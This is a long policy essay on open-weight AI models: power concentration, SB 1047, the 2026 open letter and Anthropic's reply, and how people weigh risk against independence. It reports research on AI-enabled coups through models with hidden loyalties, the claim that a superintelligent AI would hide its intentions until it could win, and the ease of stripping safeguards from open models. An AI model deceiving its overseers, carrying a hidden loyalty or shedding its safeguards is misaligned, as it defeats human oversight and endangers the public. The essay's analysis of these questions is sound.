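Open weights can limit a monopoly over time only if somebody keeps publishing new ones. Alderson worried that developers were stopping. Meta had kept its newest model closed, Alibaba was increasingly offering its models only as a service, and the makers of Kimi and Mistral had added restrictions to their licenses. Heavybit's *The Base Layer Will Be Open* describes how much the supply of open models depends on a few people. Alibaba's Qwen team lost three of its leaders within ten weeks early in 2026, and in March Microsoft hired three senior figures from Ai2, an American non-profit that publishes its models in full.

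AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* found that Meta's turn to closed models caused little disruption to the open ecosystem, and Meta has since resumed releasing open models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz shows that the most used open models have changed repeatedly, from DeepSeek's to MiniMax's and Kimi, and later to several others. No single developer's withdrawal would end open release, but most of these developers are Chinese and are subject to the same government.

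If all developers of open-weight models stopped releasing them, existing models would remain available but would soon be outdated. If closed models kept improving at the pace Mozilla measured while open models stayed the same, closed models could handle tasks almost eight times as long after a year.

Money is the main reason to expect fewer open-weight releases. Lambert, who works at Ai2, told Ball that its budget of roughly $100 million could train decent models, but that he could already see them falling behind. He said nobody had ever given away something that cost a trillion dollars in order to sell more of another product. Ball was optimistic about open models in the long run but fairly pessimistic about the next five years.

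Nvidia can afford to support open-weight models because it sells chips to nearly everyone. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, where more than 18 million people share over three million models, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia promised that the site would stay open to every developer and would not require its chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) described the deal as tightening Nvidia's grip on the tools that the AI industry depends on. Anyone can copy the models elsewhere, so the purchase does not give Nvidia control over what people have already published. But a dominant chip maker would own the main place where people look for open models, and publishing more weights would not reduce that concentration.

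### Mythos, scaling and the case for wider access

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argued in its June essay that restricting the strongest models concentrates power, even when the motive is sincerely safety. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview, then the government began screening some models before release, and later it issued the export order. With each step, fewer people decided who could use the best AI. The center also warned that officials could use safety controls to punish a company they disliked, and noted that the order followed Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Meanwhile, the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from hackers.

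The essay accepted that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. It also predicted that an open model with the same abilities would appear within a year, which weakens its warning about power. If the prediction is correct, any one restriction gives insiders less than a year's advantage. They stay ahead only because they will have a newer model by then, and how much power that gives them depends on how fast AI is improving, as Buterin showed with his arithmetic about leads.

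Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on safety at OpenAI, thinks concentration in AI has a more basic cause than any company's release policy. In *All Watched Over* (2026), on the blog Windows on Theory, he recalled the hobbyists of the 1970s who wanted small, cheap computers to replace the mainframes owned by large institutions, and who got them when the personal computer arrived. AI has moved in the opposite direction, because developers make models more capable by using more chips, data and electricity. The few organizations that can pay for this may capture most of the value, and Barak worried that concentration could be the "default path".

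He did not think it was inevitable. He wrote that people and lawmakers can decide how much efficiency or safety to give up for individual freedom. "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence", he wrote, including a well-behaved AI. He doubted that anyone could reach a decentralized future by centralized means, and Buterin makes the same objection to the plan for careful companies to race ahead.

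Barak's comparison is right about the frontier, but any fixed level of ability does spread the way the personal computer did. Epoch AI found that a consumer chip can run models as good as the best of a year earlier. A person who wants a good translator or a capable lawyer's assistant will soon have one at home, but it won't match the strongest system in existence. Open weights can therefore protect people's independence in daily life much more easily than they can balance the power of a company or a state.

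### Research on AI-enabled coups

Some safety researchers fear concentrated power as much as accelerationists do. In April 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought published *AI-Enabled Coups*, on how a small group could use AI to seize power. They reasoned that people who take over a country have always needed soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate, that those workers can refuse, and that this protection disappears once AI can do their work.

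They described three dangers. A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to that person. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that a government or army later adopts. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI capabilities that would help them take power, such as hacking or military planning.

Open weights are most useful against exclusive access, because rivals would have models nearly as good. They may help expose hidden loyalties by letting outsiders examine a model, but a model that many governments download could also spread a hidden loyalty widely. They do little about a loyal AI workforce, which would run on whatever chips its master controls.

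Davidson and his co-authors mostly recommended other measures. They wanted developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, to audit models for hidden loyalties, and to share powerful abilities with several independent institutions instead of a single leader. They also wanted governments to require that military AI obey the law. Training AI to refuse conflicts with open release, since anyone who downloads a model can train away its refusals. Both plotters and the people trying to stop them could then use the model.

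*The coup that arrived early* overstates the case when it argues that Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing have already turned the report's warning into reality. Glasswing gave selected organizations abilities that others lacked, but there were many of them, and the purpose was to repair software. This is closer to the sharing that the report recommended than to exclusive access by a leader. The danger is more plausible inside the AI companies, which have stronger models that nobody outside can use. Jake Gold's proposed law on publishing weights would not cover those models.

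Hadshar has also warned about slower processes, such as growing inequality and people losing the ability to understand what is happening around them. Cheap, widely available models may help more against these processes than against a sudden coup, because no single contest decides how they turn out.

### Sharing computing power as well as weights

Andy Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, took the dangers of AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons seriously but thought the shift toward a few private companies controlling access to AI had received too little scrutiny. He rejected "openness at all costs" and called for a research commons with enough resources to compete with those companies. After the June order, others proposed that the European Union pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Britain has its own £1.1 billion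 plan for AI hardware and a £500 million fund for domestic AI.

Shared computing power does not remove gatekeepers by itself. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* points out that if a public cooperative hands out access to closed models, whoever runs the cooperative becomes the gatekeeper. It recommends combining shared computing power with open weights, for example by requiring developers who train models on public computers to release the weights. BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer and published in 2022, roughly followed this approach. It never competed with the best closed models, but many people had a say in how it was built.

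A larger version would need much more money. Ball suggested to Lambert that sovereign wealth funds and pension funds could contribute. He said that Yann LeCun expects a global consortium to build the most important models because no country will accept another country owning them. Ball disliked the idea, calling it "a socialist outcome", but admitted that Washington's treatment of Anthropic had probably made it more likely.

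## What each side has asked of governments

Both sides have asked for public computing power, one of the few requests they share. SB 1047, the California safety bill that Hendrycks's group co-sponsored in 2024, included a plan for a public computing cluster. The companies that defended open weights in July 2026 also asked Washington to give startups and researchers more access to computing. The two sides agree much less about rules for publishing models, and each has often denied making demands that its opponents attributed to it.

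### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act in February 2024. That August, it passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that Hinton and Bengio had endorsed it.

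The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models", those that took more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and more than $100 million of computing to train. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that 10^26 calculations was roughly ten times the computing used to train any model existing at the time. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model, using at least three-tenths of the 10^26 threshold, became the developer of a new covered model.

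Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a modified copy would cause or materially enable such a harm.

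The state's attorney general could seek civil penalties if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones, in addition to any damages. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits were $10 million and $30 million.

The bill also contained its own version of a marginal-risk test, which excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than a covered model. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a rival's covered model that was already public. This rule avoids much of the problem of each release looking harmless compared with the last one. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the exception would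 not cover a model that synthesized obscure virology papers to help someone make a biological weapon.

### Whether the bill would have banned open source

The bill's loudest opponents were Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), and Y Combinator. LeCun and Howard also opposed it. Howard thought the law should govern how people deploy models in products and leave developers free to release them.

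Some critics shared the bill's aims. Mozilla (2024), Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI wrote to Wiener to support responsible development and ask for changes that would protect the open-source community. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, Representative Zoe Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models because they would be liable for what other people did with them. An *Open Letter* urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, claiming that the bill "would stifle open-source AI development".

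| Opponents' claim | What the final text provided |
|---|---|
| Open models would need a "kill switch" | The shutdown duty covered only models the developer still controlled |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | No new criminal liability; an earlier draft had punished only deliberate lies |
| Startups that modify open models would fall under the law | Duties began only above $10 million of fine-tuning |
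| Developers would stop publishing weights | No general ban, but no release at an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm |

The kill-switch claim had some basis for a while. In June 2024 the bill defined a full shutdown as covering "a covered model", without saying that the developer had to control it. Wiener wrote on July 1 that a recent amendment had made this limit "crystal clear", but Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) found the wording still ambiguous at that point. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who said the provision would kill open-source AI, had therefore found a flaw in the drafting, which the legislature fixed in August by adding the missing words.

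The claim about startups was weaker. In its August letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would soon cover many startups, noting that at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1 405B, already exceeded the threshold for fine-tuning. But these models were trained from scratch, so they fell under a higher threshold, which none had reached. The firm was right that a limit on calculations alone would cover more companies as chips improved, which is why the bill also set a minimum cost.

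Opponents' best argument was that the bill required more of developers who published their weights than of those who kept them closed. Developers' tests had to address modifications after training, including the removal of safeguards. Brookings noted that someone could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Anyone planning to publish a covered model would therefore have had to judge it without its safeguards, while the developer of a closed model could count its filters and monitoring as part of its reasonable care.

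SB 1047 would have prohibited publishing a very expensive model if, with its safeguards removed, it would seriously help someone cause a catastrophe. It would have allowed publishing all other models. Seger and colleagues had proposed roughly the same rule. The bill fell far short of banning open source, and no open model at the time was large enough for it to cover.

The bill could still have discouraged some harmless releases, because companies could not be sure how a jury would interpret "unreasonable risk". Brookings thought this mattered only where the bill went beyond existing negligence law, which already requires reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz had argued that existing law is narrower, since contracts block many negligence claims against software makers. But the rule the firm cited applies to purely financial losses and would not stop people from suing over deaths.

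### The veto and the federal Action Plan

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) did not mention open source. He objected that the bill regulated only the most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

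Accelerationists wanted SB 1047 vetoed, but the reason for the veto should worry them. A law based on what a model can do, regardless of its size, could cover many open models that SB 1047 would not have covered.

Federal policy then moved in their direction. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 and drafted in part by Dean Ball, said that the choice between open and closed release belonged to the developer, and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It argued that startups can use such models without depending on one supplier, and that American ones might become a world standard. The plan also sought easier access to computing power for startups and academics. But it called for the government to evaluate whether frontier systems could help with weapons development or cyberattacks.

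### The threat to Chinese models and the July letter

A year later, the same administration was considering limits on Chinese open models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) cites an Axios report that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025. American companies would have needed a license to use those laboratories' models. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against foreign developers that copied American models. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 by distillation.

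On July 12, Nathan Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open model clearly stronger than GLM-5.2. He urged the companies that depend on open models to form a coalition.

Twelve days later, a coalition published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) credits Microsoft with organizing it, while Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) credits Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the most prominent executive behind the cause and, according to Willison, promoted it in his first tweet.

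The signers made both the defense argument, that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and the monopoly argument, that a small number of closed models creates "single points of failure". They also wrote that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control of the weights and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they opposed prohibition as the response. They asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defended distillation.

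Andreessen's firm signed the letter, although it was much milder than his 2023 essay, which had opposed all regulatory barriers to open-source AI.

OpenAI and Google were not among the first signatories but joined within days. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* counted 77 signatories on July 28, without Amazon or Anthropic. Amazon had signed by August 2, when Willison counted 235, but Anthropic never did. The later list includes the three organizations that had asked Wiener for changes in 2024, as well as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, security companies whose researchers have documented hackers using open models.

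### Dario Amodei's reply and his critics

Amodei replied for Anthropic three days after the letter. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about his main fears, because it would not affect an authoritarian army, and terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal.

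He asked for three things instead:

1. Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
2. Act against distillation on an industrial scale, which he thought could bring Chinese laboratories to within a few months of American ones.
3. Require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones.

Amodei agreed with the signers that open weights widen access and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders, giving the example of biology, where an attack might be much quicker to prepare than a defense. He wanted pre-release tests to settle such questions. The signers had asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Whether a test can demonstrate a harm, or someone has to suffer it first, matters a great deal because nobody can withdraw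 an open-weight model after its release.

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, was unpersuaded. His headline continued, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." He compared distillation to reading, and thought it hypocritical for American AI companies to call it theft, since they had trained on whatever text they could find and Anthropic had paid a large settlement over pirated books. He also doubted some officials' suggestion that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Fable 5, because Fable 5 had been available for only about 18 days before Moonshot unveiled K3. This is a good argument against copying from Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out copying from Anthropic's earlier models.

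Lambert had made a similar accusation two weeks before Amodei's reply. He argued that products built on open models depend on those models continuing to improve, so the measures Anthropic wanted against distillation amounted to banning nearly all Chinese open models in the United States. He called this regulatory capture, meaning a company's use of regulation for its own advantage. He added that if Anthropic's models were as powerful as it claimed, it should be able to secure its service against copying.

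Lambert and Masnick are right that Anthropic would gain if its requests succeeded, and that Chinese open models would fall further behind. But the requests would not make those models illegal, and Americans could still download and run whatever Chinese laboratories managed to publish. Lambert also agreed with Amodei that measures in the United States alone would not be enough. He wrote that a bad actor could easily evade a ban that applied only in the United States, and that only a global agreement could limit open models. Amodei thought that testing would have to be global and include China.

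The request for mandatory testing comes closest to a ban, because tests achieve little unless a government can stop the release of a model that fails. Testers would also have to examine open models with their safeguards removed, as SB 1047 would in effect have required. Amodei's rule would therefore block some open models while allowing closed ones of the same ability. He did not propose a pass mark, so nobody can tell how many models the rule would block.

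*Responsibility follows control*, written by an open-weights supporter, fairly concluded that the two sides disagreed less about whether open weights create risk than about when the risk justifies a restriction, and whether restrictions would improve safety or mainly concentrate power. The proposals that summer to keep Americans from using open models came largely from officials who talked about theft and Chinese competition. Safety advocates' priority was the pace of automated AI development. Four days after the July letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing it.

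### What Washington did next

On August 4, the White House showed AI companies its plan for testing leading models before release, which followed from an executive order Trump signed in June. Submitting models was voluntary, though some in the industry thought it risky not to. The plan exempted American open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the government wanted to test only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, but might review open models later if their capabilities rose sharply.

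The exemption was nearly the reverse of what the irreversibility argument recommends, since testing before release matters most for a model that cannot be recalled. It made more sense as a judgment about the models' capabilities. American open models were then well behind the closed ones, and the strongest open models came from China, where a voluntary American program had no influence.

The administration did not publish the plan, and in October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still unsure which models it covered. In late September, Hedlin (2026) wrote in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that what to do about open weights had received surprisingly little attention, even as Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington. He wanted the government to make developing safer American open models a national priority.

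By early December 2026 the United States had imposed no general ban on open weights. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon published Ergo on December 1. Lambert's forecast, which runs until January 12, 2027, could still come true. He suggested that an American company could ease the pressure in Washington by publishing a model as capable as the Chinese ones, and he had less faith in Meta than in Microsoft to do it. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October.

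Of Amodei's three requests, the government has gone furthest on chips, with its November rule on Chinese companies' remote access to them.

The defenders of open weights lost their best-known executive the same month, when Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*). Newspapers had spent two weeks reporting on his personal relationships and on an allegation that Chinese intelligence had recruited one woman to spy on him. The scandal did not concern open weights, and his departure has not changed Nvidia's commercial interest in them.

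### What a ban could reach

Supporters of a ban on dangerous open models reject the objection that only criminals would keep using them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that people said the same about gun laws, which governments passed anyway, with great benefit to public safety. Most people get weights from Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law.

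The argument for banning hosting is most convincing for the largest models. Compressed to one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. Few people own that much hardware, so a ban on hosting would put K3 out of most Americans' reach. The ban would do little about a model like Meta's Muse Glimmer, which runs on one graphics chip and can spread from person to person as the first LLaMA did.

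Even for the largest models, a ban would restrict honest users much more than criminals, who could rent a copy from a host abroad. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban on Chinese models to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices, and predicts that other countries would retaliate. A ban limited to models that fail a safety test would do much less harm than one based on country of origin, because it would leave most Chinese models available.

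Lawyers have only begun to work through the details. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The US Constitution may also limit regulation. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless. His advice would also apply to mandatory testing if developers had to pass before publishing.

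## Estimates of risk and commitments to decentralization

Vagle's case for free-speech protections does not depend on how dangerous a model is, but Amodei's case for testing depends almost entirely on that. People on both sides often answer arguments about risk with arguments about rights, or the reverse, which rarely persuades anyone.

### A test that sorts people into four types

A person's position on publishing a model rests on an estimate of risk if evidence about risk would change it. This is true of a supporter who would change sides if researchers showed that publication would greatly raise the chance of a catastrophe, and of an opponent who would change sides if they showed that it added no risk. Anyone who would not change sides is relying on something else, such as a belief that no company should control AI.

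Both supporters and opponents of publishing model weights can therefore be conditional, meaning that evidence could change their position, or committed, meaning that it could not. An opponent is anyone who wants to keep at least some models unpublished. Few people have answered the questions directly, so the table separates stated positions from inferred ones.

| Type | By their own statements | By inference |
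|---|---|---|
| Conditional supporter | Hugh Zhang, Mark Zuckerberg, Nathan Lambert | Salvatore Sanfilippo |
| Committed supporter | Nobody | Guillaume Verdon, Philipp Weidmann |
| Conditional opponent | Dan Hendrycks, Dario Amodei | Zvi Mowshowitz |
| Committed opponent | Nobody | Some American officials |

Zhang excluded destructive technologies, Zuckerberg set conditions for release, and Lambert named a red line in hacking. Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, thinks AI could cause human extinction but considers open weights the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a laboratory, and he worries more about a secret model leaking than about a company publishing one it has tested and sold for months. These are estimates, so he would presumably reconsider if they proved wrong.

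Weidmann developed Heretic, a tool that strips safeguards from open models. He told NPR in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) that criminal use is "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". That suggests he would accept a good deal of added crime, but he was not talking about pandemics, so it is weak evidence that he would accept a higher risk of those. The same inference is weak for Verdon, who admitted to Leahy that he values things other than growth.

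Amodei wrote for Anthropic that conclusions about the risk of open models should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Mowshowitz sounds more absolute in his newsletter issue *AI #179 Part 2*, where he used the heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". But he added that people can disagree about the level of ability at which the danger begins, and that this level had "proven higher than I expected". So he would probably accept weaker open models.

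Committed opponents of open-weight models are hard to find, because nobody in the table has objected to a model they believed harmless. The most likely examples are the officials who wanted to keep out Chinese models because of copying and competition, since neither complaint depends on what a model can do.

People can also misjudge what would change their minds, so it helps to see how they respond when the facts change. Mowshowitz quoted Dean Ball's remark that the arguments of summer 2026 repeated those over SB 1047, although many of the risks the bill addressed were now happening. Mowshowitz concluded that the rhetoric had never depended much on whether the threats were proven. His suspicion is fair, but the summer's most dramatic event, the break-in at Hugging Face, involved closed models, and Sanfilippo took it as support for his view that the danger lies inside the laboratories.

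### Independence as a good in itself

The test can make one kind of estimate look like a commitment. George Hotz, in a remark collected by Quotewise, said that everyone should be scared of powerful AI, but that he was "much less scared" of everyone having it than of a small trusted group having it. He would probably favor release even if it led to a lot of misuse, but his reason, that he expects a monopoly to be worse, is still a prediction about harm.

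Suppose a company controls the best model but charges little, never spies on its customers and never refuses a reasonable request. Someone who would still want the model's weights is committed to decentralization itself, because they value independence for its own sake.

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave a reason for this in *Republicanism* (1997), which is not about AI. He argued that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master suffers little interference but is still unfree. Pettit called the absence of such power "freedom as non-domination". By this standard, a closed model's customers depend on the company's goodwill even when nothing goes wrong.

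Konwinski came close to this argument in discussing Anthropic's decision to change Fable 5's behavior without telling users. He thought the problem was less the decision than that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make". He called many leaders of the frontier laboratories thoughtful, but wrote that "good intentions are not a governance system". According to AI Productivity, Hotz argued similarly in a 2026 essay that laboratories with concentrated computing, talent and authority centralize power no matter who runs them.

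Other supporters of open-weight models focus on ownership. An article in Tech Policy Press compared closed AI products to tractors that farmers bought but whose software the manufacturer still controlled, which made the farmers "owners on paper but renters in practice". In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) warned of "digital feudalism", in which people cannot inspect, adapt or control the services they use. In *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, Jeffries praised Linux because nobody needs permission to use it or has to prove that they share the views of people in power.

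Some also argue for variety in what models say. Weidmann objected that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable, which he found intellectually stifling. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, fears that whoever controls the models everyone uses could filter what people learn. It thinks this would be dangerous even if AI stopped improving, whereas Howard thought people could live with a monopoly over such AI.

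Pettit's theory also supports some limits on openness. A stranger who can use a downloaded model to attack someone has arbitrary power over that person too. Pettit thought that laws need not dominate the people they bind, provided those people can contest and control them. His argument therefore fits public rules with a right of appeal better than a company's private judgment or no rules at all.

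Competition among closed models could also protect independence. If customers could easily move their data and work between several of them, they could leave a company that treated them badly. But they would still depend on these companies as a group, and one government could restrict all of them at once, as Washington restricted Anthropic.

In *Intelligence wants to be free*, Catalini criticized his own side. He had worked on Libra, a digital currency project begun by Facebook, and thought its backers had been naive about decentralization. He warned that opponents of closed AI now often rely on faith in openness when they should argue against closed AI from first principles.

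### Whether independence can outweigh any risk

The invented example from the safety case can also account for the value of independence. In that example, publishing the model brings a practical benefit of 10 and might cause a harm of 100. Let *V* be the value of people owning the model, beyond its practical uses. Publishing is better than never publishing when 10 + *V* is greater than the probability of harm times its size. If the probability is 30%, *V* must be above 20, which is twice the practical benefit. If the possible harm is instead 10,000 and its probability is 5%, *V* must be above 490.

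Anyone who gives independence a finite value therefore has a limit on the risk they would accept for it, even if they have never worked out what that limit is. Someone who gave it infinite value would have to publish a model certain to kill everybody, even though no one would be left to own it. A person can also treat ownership as a right that a catastrophe can override but ordinary harms cannot, as many people treat free speech. Such a person might oppose restricting open models to prevent a rise in fraud and still refuse to publish a tool for making pandemics.

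None of the supporters in the table has claimed that decentralization is worth any risk, however large. Howard came closest when he compared openness to giving everyone the vote, but he also believed that defenders would win. Buterin fears both anarchy and totalitarianism, so he has to weigh one against the other. If Ball is right that some accelerationists like putting AI beyond the reach of governments, they may accept more risk than the others, but they have not stated a limit. Supporters usually deny that the risk is large, so they don't have to say how much they would accept.

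Independence can even be a reason to withhold a model. Mowshowitz argued that if dangerous models spread, whoever stays in control will impose mass surveillance or something worse, and that not releasing them would have kept everyone "a lot more free". Howard also predicted surveillance, but as a result of enforcing restrictions on models. Which of them is right depends on how dangerous models become and how much monitoring the restrictions require, so even people who care only about freedom need estimates of risk.

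### What the safety side would keep believing

Safety advocates have their own commitments, including trust in central oversight. Someone might prefer a few large, licensed developers even if open models added little risk, because those developers could be held responsible for accidents. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thought regulation might be easier with a stable group of large companies, and noted that Hugging Face had a liable party to turn to after OpenAI's models broke in. But the case for oversight also depends on how the overseers behave. The order against Fable 5 took the model from its customers while a free model could do what had alarmed the government. That should lower anyone's trust in this kind of oversight at least a little.

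Some people mainly want AI development to slow down. Holly Elmore, who organized the 2023 protest at Meta and leads PauseAI US, wants a pause on frontier development as the default. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) argues that an advantage of this position is that it "works under uncertainty about exactly how dangerous frontier AI is". New estimates of risk would therefore rarely change her view. But she has also asked for approval like that required for medicines, which a harmless model could presumably get, so her opposition seems to be conditional, though she demands a lot of proof. If Ball is right that free models slow frontier development, anyone who still objects to open weights must have a reason besides slowing AI, such as misuse.

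Reluctance to do anything irreversible can also become a fixed rule. In the invented example, waiting was better at a 5% chance of harm and worse at a 1% chance. A person who would wait at 1%, and still wait at 0.1%, is no longer weighing the harms of acting against those of waiting. Such a rule also leaves out the permanent harms of delay, which include the monopoly that Howard feared and, as Sanfilippo pointed out, deaths that faster medical progress would have prevented.

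Nobody has shown that the added risk is large or that it is nil, so the dispute is about what to do in the meantime. The signers of the July letter wanted restrictions to follow demonstrated harms, while Elmore wants evidence of safety first. Two people could agree on every estimate, including how uncertain it is, and still disagree about who has the burden of proof. Each side's position on that question is probably its most important commitment, and people seldom defend it openly.

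### Scott Alexander's case for waiting

In his August 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property. He thought that if AI becomes central to life, open weights could determine whether people are "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He also thought that open weights would let criminals hack, harass and perhaps make weapons, and that they probably would not last. He said he was neutral and declined to campaign against them.

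He argues that the public hates preparing for a disaster and loves reacting to one, so people should spend their influence on prevention only when waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets this condition, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it could win, but that hacking does not, because the government would ban open weights long before hackers ruined the internet. Biological attacks probably do not either, in his view, because most bioterrorists kill nobody and AI would make them twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. He expects officials would panic and "ban everything" once someone killed two people with an AI-assisted anthrax letter.

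He thinks that fighting the supporters of open weights now would fail and use up safety advocates' goodwill. He would rather the advocates state their prediction honestly and take no action, and he thinks the supporters deserve the chance to prove him wrong.

Alexander's position is conditional by this test, and his record supports this. He has said that he opposed openness in OpenAI's early years because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that anyone could improve once they leaked. He worries less now because training needs enormous computing power, so people can use a published model without being able to build its successor. His neutrality also shows that what people campaign for is a poor guide to what they believe.

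Alexander raised one objection himself. Attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody might attempt one between the doubling of effectiveness and the thousandfold increase. If effectiveness doubled every four months, a rate invented for illustration, going from twofold to a thousandfold would take nine doublings, or three years. The database cited in the RAND study implies at most 18 deadly biological attacks in 50 years. At that rate, one would expect about one in three years, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none. If effectiveness doubled every two months, the chance of none would be 58%. Alexander replied that AI would probably make attacks more frequent too. If it tripled the number of attacks, the chance of none in three years would fall to about 4%, so the strength of the objection depends heavily on whether he is right.

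Elmore thinks a disaster changes policy only if people already know what it would mean and what to do next. She imagined an AI that kills several thousand intensive-care patients by many different means. Hospitals blame power cuts or faulty software at first, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on. Open weights make the cause harder to trace, because no company has a record of the requests when an attacker runs a model at home. Following Alexander's advice to state the prediction honestly would prepare people somewhat, but much less than Elmore wants.

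A ban passed after the first disaster could also fail to stop people from using the model that caused it, since nobody could recall the copies. Alexander's argument works best if each new level of danger comes from a new model that a government can still block.

Lawmakers may also respond only to the disaster they have just seen. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large companies to be able to shut their models down. Mowshowitz noted that the bill exempts open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. The exemption is reasonable as a response to an incident involving closed models, but it does nothing to prepare for one involving open models. If a disaster with an open model led to a panicked ban, people who value ownership would lose harmless models too, so they may have more to gain than anyone from a narrow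 rule agreed in advance.

Alexander argues differently about slowing AI down. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he wrote that a slowdown would take a long time to coordinate, so people who wait until they need one will start too late. This fits his theory, since he expects no useful warning of a takeover. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the companion site to their book, they say that any AI clumsy enough to cause a visible disaster would be much weaker than the kind they fear. But a testing system for biological abilities also takes time to build, so Alexander's reason for starting early on a slowdown applies at least partly to open models.

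### Commercial interest as a third explanation

A company may support or oppose open weights because the policy is profitable, without much of a risk estimate or a principle about decentralization behind its position. Artzi, a Cornell professor, complained in July 2026 that interests on every side had taken over the debate. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic have valuations to protect, and Nvidia benefits when many companies train models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, and academics like him depend on open models for their research. He disclosed that he also works for Google DeepMind, and left Google out of his discussion.

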